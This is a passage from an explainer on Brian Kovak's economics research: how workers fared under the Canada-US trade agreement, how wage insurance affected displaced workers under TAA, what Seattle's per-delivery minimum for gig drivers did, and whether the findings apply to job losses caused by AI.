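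Earnings followed a similar pattern. Over 16 years, the larger Canadian cut reduced the total earnings of less steady workers by an estimated 3 percent or so, which is also indistinguishable from zero. For steady workers, the effect was 2.3 percent of one year's pay. David Autor and colleagues had found a loss of 38 percent of a year's pay in an equivalent comparison of American workers facing Chinese competition.

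Less steady workers at large firms were again the exception. The larger Canadian tariff cut lowered their earnings by 7.0 percent, while a larger American cut raised them by 5.2 percent, so a worker whose industry had both lost only slightly overall. In a companion paper, *Distributional Impacts of the Canada-US Free Trade Agreement* (2023), Kovak and Morrow found that the agreement had little effect on earnings inequality among manufacturing workers.

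In the University of Toronto article *Department of Economics study*, Baggott (2025) summed up the results as short-term pain and long-term gain. Baggott is right about the short-term pain but overstates the long-term gain, because workers' long-run earnings hardly changed on average.

The main estimates also leave out some of the people who probably lost most, because the sample includes only people who already worked in manufacturing. Industries with larger Canadian tariff cuts grew much more slowly, and about 63 percent of the shortfall in jobs was among people who had not been in the labor force between 1984 and 1988. Firms mostly adjusted by hiring fewer newcomers. Kovak and Morrow report this shift in hiring but do not trace what the people who weren't hired did instead.

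### Why did Canada differ from Brazil?

In Brazil, workers in hard-hit regions had still not made up their lost formal earnings after 20 years, while most workers in Canada had recovered within 16.

Part of the contrast may come from the fact that the Brazilian studies compare regions, while the Canadian study compares industries. If a tariff cut lowers wages throughout a clothing town, as in the specific-factors model, a comparison between industries in that town would show no gap, even though everyone there had become poorer. The Canadian tax records locate workers only by province, so Kovak and Morrow could not repeat the regional analysis. Their results show that workers in exposed industries did about as well as other manufacturing workers, but a badly hit town could still have suffered as a whole.

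Kovak and Morrow think the difference is real, and they first rule out several simple explanations. The shock was large. American imports' share of the Canadian market rose by 40 percentage points, roughly four times the rise in China's share of either the Canadian or the American market. Canadians did not live in places with an unusually wide range of industries. The economy was not booming either, since unemployment rose from 7.6 percent in 1989 to 11.4 percent in 1993.

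Their explanation is that the agreement cut tariffs on both sides. Some Canadian factories lost business to imports, but others gained better access to a huge export market and could hire the workers who left. Brazil opened its own market without a comparable opening abroad, so its displaced workers had no similar growth in factory jobs to turn to.

To test this, Kovak and Morrow measured how much each industry's workers stood to gain from tariff cuts in the industries they might move to:

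outside-option cut for industry j = the sum over other industries i of (share of j's movers who went to i) × (tariff cut in i)

The shares come from moves between manufacturing industries in 1985 and 1986, before the agreement. If furniture workers who changed industry had usually gone to sawmills, an American tariff cut on lumber gets a large weight for furniture workers. Steady workers whose related industries had larger American tariff cuts spent 1.7 percent more time in other manufacturing jobs, and less steady workers spent 1.1 percent more.

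The effects are in the direction the explanation predicts, but they are small. For less steady workers, 1.1 percent is about a month and a half over 16 years, while the larger Canadian tariff cut reduced their time in their original industry by almost eight months. Many of them went into construction and services. Kovak and Morrow argue that the export industries helped there too, because workers who stayed in manufacturing weren't competing for those jobs.

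They also point to the effects of competition from China, whose exports grew without a matching opening of its market to Canadian goods. The free trade agreement did not make mass layoffs more likely, but a larger increase in Chinese competition raised a firm's chance of a mass layoff by 3.8 percentage points, and existing workers lost jobs as well as newcomers. So Canada's labor market did not adjust smoothly to every trade shock. But the two shocks also differed in other ways. Canadian firms knew the tariff schedule up to ten years ahead and had time to shrink by hiring less, while they had no such schedule for China's growth.

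## Which policies for workers has he tested, and what does he say about AI?

Kovak's trade research measures what workers lose when jobs disappear. He has also evaluated two policies meant to raise workers' incomes. Wage insurance helped people who lost jobs to trade return to work sooner. A minimum payment per delivery left the monthly earnings of Seattle's gig drivers roughly unchanged.

### How wage insurance worked

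Under TAA, displaced workers had to retrain to keep their extended unemployment benefits. Older workers are less likely to retrain because they have fewer working years left to use a new skill. From 2009, after a little-used pilot, the program gave workers aged 50 or over another option. If they took a job that paid less than their old one, the government would pay up to half the difference for up to two years.

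In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) give the example of a worker who used to earn $50,000 and finds a job at $40,000. The insurance pays half the gap, so this worker would receive $5,000 a year for two years, reaching the $10,000 maximum per worker under the rules in force after 2011. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $36,000 would qualify for $12,000 a year and reach that cap after ten months. Workers whose new jobs paid more than $50,000 got nothing, regardless of their previous pay.

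The two years began when the worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out (usually after 26 weeks), whichever came first, so a person who spent a year out of work could collect for only 18 months. The average recipient got about $5,600, and more than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021. TAA stopped taking new workers in 2022, so people who lose their jobs to imports today can't use it.

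### Comparing workers on either side of 50

Hyman and colleagues compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. The two groups should be nearly identical except that only the older one could get wage insurance right away. Comparing recipients with other displaced workers would have revealed little about the policy, because every recipient had, by definition, found a new job and taken a pay cut.

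They matched TAA petitions with linked employer-employee data from the Census Bureau, covering 24 states and the District of Columbia. The sample has 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms, tracked for up to four years after they lost their jobs. The rule depended on a worker's age when starting the new job, so a 49-year-old could become old enough to qualify while still unemployed. The main estimates leave out workers in this position, and a method that includes them gives similar results.

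Hyman, Kovak and colleagues missed the effect in an earlier paper, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021). They compared workers aged 50 to 54 with those aged 45 to 49 and found little difference. Older displaced workers do worse, and across such wide age groups this decline hid the jump at 50.

Turning 50 also makes it easier to qualify for disability benefits in the United States, and those benefits lead some people to stop working. Simply comparing workers on either side of 50 would mix the effects of disability benefits and wage insurance. To separate them, Hyman and colleagues looked at workers whose TAA petitions the Department of Labor had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance.

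Of the 76,500 workers, 28,000 had approved petitions and 48,500 had denied ones. Two years after displacement, employment jumped by 8.8 percentage points at age 50 among approved workers and dropped by 7.7 points among denied workers. If disability benefits would have lowered employment among approved workers by the same 7.7 points, wage insurance raised it by about 16.5 points (8.8 + 7.7).

### What happened to eligible workers

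Eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four years. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 more, not counting the payments. The table gives the main estimates, which cover everyone eligible, including those who never received a payment.

| Outcome | Effect of eligibility | Workers just under 50 |
|---|---|---|
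| Time until the first new job | 1.0 quarter shorter | 5.9 quarters |
| Total time out of work over four years | 1.3 quarters shorter | 7.2 quarters |
| Found any new job within four years | No detectable change | 80% |
| Earnings in first full quarter of new job | No detectable change | $7,929 |
| Changed industry within four years | No detectable change | 69% |
| Total earnings over four years | $18,260 higher | $68,630 |

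About two-thirds of the extra earnings came from spending more time employed. Early supporters of wage insurance had also hoped it would help people move from declining industries to growing ones. Most workers in the sample changed industry, but eligible workers did so no more often than others. Eligible workers also didn't end up at noticeably worse firms, which had been the main fear about subsidizing low-paid jobs.

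The size of the earnings gain depends heavily on the denied workers. A chart in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, NBER's summary of the paper, shows their four-year earnings dropping by about $14,000 at age 50. So most of the $18,260 gain seems to come from the adjustment for disability benefits rather than from a visible rise in approved workers' earnings. If those benefits affected approved workers less than denied workers, the true gain would be smaller.

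Hyman and colleagues tested the adjustment at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change. Employment and earnings fell among approved workers at 55 by about as much as they had among denied workers at 50. This is good support for the adjustment, although it comes from workers five years older.

The estimated earnings gain also depends on which firms are included. Many workers had never heard of wage insurance, so the main estimates use only the kinds of firms where workers were most likely to claim it, which account for about half of the approved petitions. When Hyman and colleagues made this selection looser or stricter, the gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000.

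### Why a wage subsidy shortens unemployment

For a worker whose old job paid w₀ and whose new one would pay a lower wage w, the subsidy makes the job worth

w + ½ (w₀ − w)

An offer of $30,000 to someone who used to earn $50,000 is therefore worth $40,000, while an offer of $46,000 is worth $48,000, so the lowest offers increase the most. In standard models of job search, an unemployed worker accepts any offer above a minimum called the reservation wage. Wage insurance lowers that minimum because the subsidy adds to low wages. It also gives people a reason to search harder, since finding a job now pays more.

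Hyman and colleagues found no fall in pay in new jobs, although a drop in the lowest pay workers would accept should have caused one. They attribute this to employers making worse offers to people who have been out of work longer. Eligible workers accepted less at any given moment, but they were looking earlier, when offers were better, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

When the three economists put these forces into a job-search model, wage insurance shortened the time out of work by 0.46 to 0.58 quarters. That is about half the reduction they measured, though within the margin of error. They chose some of the model's parameters to match the measured results, so the agreement shows only that the explanation is possible.

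### Did the program pay for itself?

Hyman and colleagues estimate that each eligible worker cost the government about $2,970 in payments and $149 in administration. The government saved $10,818 per eligible worker because people who returned to work sooner claimed less in unemployment benefits and paid more tax, leaving a net saving of about $7,700. Even if every eligible worker had collected the full $10,000, the government would have saved slightly more than it spent.

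Economists often compare social programs by dividing a program's value to its recipients by its net cost to the government. For unemployment insurance, the ratio is usually between 0.4 and 1, meaning that each dollar of net government spending provides 40 cents to a dollar of benefit. Hyman earlier estimated a ratio of 2.7 for retraining under TAA. Wage insurance has a negative net cost, meaning it saves the government money, so its ratio can't be interpreted in the usual way.

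Slightly over half of the savings came from lower unemployment benefits, which under TAA could last far longer than the usual 26 weeks. In a program for ordinary displaced workers, many would use up their benefits before wage insurance could reduce that spending. The extra tax revenue alone would still cover the estimated cost if workers gained as much as they did under TAA. The calculation also leaves out probable savings on disability benefits and training.

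Hyman and colleagues revised the paper in June 2024 without changing the main results. RePEc lists it as an NBER working paper and a New York Fed staff report, but lists no journal version.

### How far the results extend

The study measures the effect of wage insurance on people who lost their jobs at about 50. The average displaced worker in the United States is about 40 and has more years to benefit from changing careers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that younger workers might therefore switch industries more in response to the subsidy.

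It also covers only layoffs that the government investigated for a link to trade. The three economists reply that TAA accepted suppliers and customers of firms hurt by trade, including service firms, so the workers came from many industries and places. They also found no detectable differences in the effects by sex, race, education or local unemployment.

The program's size is a more serious limit. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims could get wage insurance, and the money went straight to workers, usually without their employer's knowledge, so employers had no reason to change the wages they offered. In *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Kovak and his coauthors acknowledge that under a larger program employers might offer lower wages, knowing that some applicants had a subsidy. Part of the subsidy would then benefit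 employers.

Under a large program, subsidized workers could also take jobs that other people would otherwise have found. The comparison at age 50 can't show whether this happens, because it measures how eligible workers fared relative to slightly younger ones, not whether total employment rose.

Foreign programs offer little guidance on these questions. Canada tested a wage subsidy with a 26-week deadline for finding full-time work, and Germany required workers to apply for its program before starting the new job. Few people used either program, and researchers found modest or unclear effects. More than 30 percent of the eligible American workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded many of them.

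### A minimum payment for each delivery

Delivery drivers who work through apps are usually independent contractors, so minimum wage laws don't cover them. Since January 13, 2024, Seattle has required the apps to pay a minimum for each delivery, before tips. The minimum is $5 or a rate of 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, whichever is higher. An app must pay at least $11.76 for a 20-minute trip of four miles.

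An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, studied the rule with data from Gridwise, an app that drivers use to track their earnings across platforms. They compared drivers who had worked mainly in Seattle with drivers elsewhere in Washington State, from August 2023 to July 2024. To keep the groups separate, they left out drivers who had worked only in the surrounding county. The two groups' work and earnings had followed similar paths before the rule took effect. The study focuses on drivers who had made more than about 20 deliveries a month, whom the policy was most likely to affect.

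*Seattle passed a law to pay gig workers more and it backfired* (Garin, Kovak and An, 2026) summarizes the results for a general audience. Base pay per delivery rose from about $5 to over $12, but lower tips offset more than a third of the increase. The apps had added fees of about $5 to Seattle orders, and Uber Eats had stopped letting customers there tip at checkout. From the second month, regular drivers also made 20 to 30 percent fewer deliveries than they would have without the law. Their monthly earnings rose briefly in the first month but otherwise did not change.

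As far as the data show, drivers were not working less, but they waited about five minutes longer between deliveries, nearly twice as long as before, and drove farther without pay to find the next one. A driver who used to make two deliveries an hour at $12 each, including tips, might now make three every two hours at $16 each and still earn $24 an hour.

An and colleagues attribute this mainly to free entry. Anyone can sign up to deliver, so higher pay attracts new drivers until longer waits between orders cancel the gain. Higher prices also reduce the number of orders. Within three months, newcomers were making most of Seattle's deliveries. This fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the earnings result because some drivers are always leaving and others joining.

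Garin and colleagues write that limiting the number of drivers, as cities once did with taxi licenses, might raise earnings but would take away the flexibility that attracts many people to the work. *How New York Improved Worker Earnings*, a reply from the Center for New York City Affairs, defends regulation. It argues that New York's rules raised pay more effectively than Seattle's and controlled the pool of drivers better, and that the app companies may have made some of their changes in Seattle to turn drivers against the law. If so, the Seattle results partly reflect how the companies chose to respond, and another city could get a different result by regulating those choices.

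Gridwise covers only about a tenth of platform drivers, but better data now exist. In April 2026 the city published *Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report*. According to the University of Washington's *Research Update* (2026), the report uses the five largest companies' records of all covered workers and offers over the first 18 months. Researchers could use such records to check whether Gridwise users are typical and whether earnings changed after July 2024.

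### What he has said about AI

Kovak's published remarks on AI are brief and concern displaced workers. In the 2024 paper, he, Hyman and Leive write that AI and the shift away from fossil fuels are likely to keep disrupting the labor market, which they see as a reason to develop new policies. They suggest that wage insurance may also suit people who lose their jobs to automation. They made the same case in the Liberty Street Economics post that July. They don't forecast in either text how many jobs AI will eliminate or how quickly.

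Kovak also led the Block Center's October 2024 conference on automation. The organizers wanted to discuss what generative AI would mean for workers who had already invested heavily in their skills. Researchers presented papers on how AI affects job matching and whether job training works. He appears not to have published a paper or given a talk or interview on AI in 2025 or 2026.

Others have since proposed wage insurance for workers displaced by AI. Third Way, a center-left think tank, puts training first in its *AI Disruption Plan*. The Hill reported that Third Way also wants better unemployment insurance and a federal wage insurance program for people who have to take lower-paid jobs because of AI.

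Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has promoted wage insurance since the 1980s. In *Wage insurance* (2015), he presented it as an idea both parties could support. His 2026 proposal, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, sets out the details and costs of a plan to protect workers from disruption by AI.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organization, warns in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) never reached many of the workers it was meant for. In *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, the center argues that governments shouldn't wait for certainty about AI before helping workers.

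Economists have been proposing wage insurance since at least 1984, so a plan that resembles the TAA program was not necessarily influenced by Kovak's study. But they lacked good evidence that wage insurance worked in the United States, and the 2024 paper was the first to estimate its effects there convincingly.

### Does evidence from trade apply to AI?

The findings on wage insurance should apply in some respects to workers displaced by AI. The insurance gives unemployed workers the same reasons to search harder and accept a lower wage whether their old jobs went to a foreign factory or to software. TAA's investigators also found it hard to separate the effects of trade and automation, so some people in the study may have lost their jobs partly to machines. And the workers were searching in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when jobs were scarce, which makes it less likely that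 wage insurance works only in a strong economy.

There is less evidence for well-paid office workers. Approved workers in the study had earned an average of about $45,000 a year, and only 17 percent had a college degree. A programmer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000 would have received nothing under TAA's rules. A program for such workers would need higher limits and would cost more per person, and nobody knows whether these workers would respond the same way.

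The number of jobs available matters even more. If AI left 60 openings for 100 displaced workers in a city, wage insurance might help 50-year-olds get those jobs first, but 40 people would still be without work unless lower wages led employers to create more jobs. The government would also save less, because each subsidized worker who found a job would leave someone else drawing benefits or paying less tax. Seattle's drivers faced a similar problem when more of them competed for fewer deliveries. In Brazil, formal jobs in the hardest-hit regions kept falling behind for much longer than the two years TAA's wage insurance lasted.

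*Resilient by Design*, a proposal for supporting workers in an AI economy, recommends different policies for different outcomes. If AI raises unemployment only briefly, workers it displaces would receive longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If it leaves many people permanently without work, the priority would shift from getting them back into jobs to guaranteeing them an income. Kovak's evidence supports wage insurance in the first case but gives little reason to expect it to work in the second.
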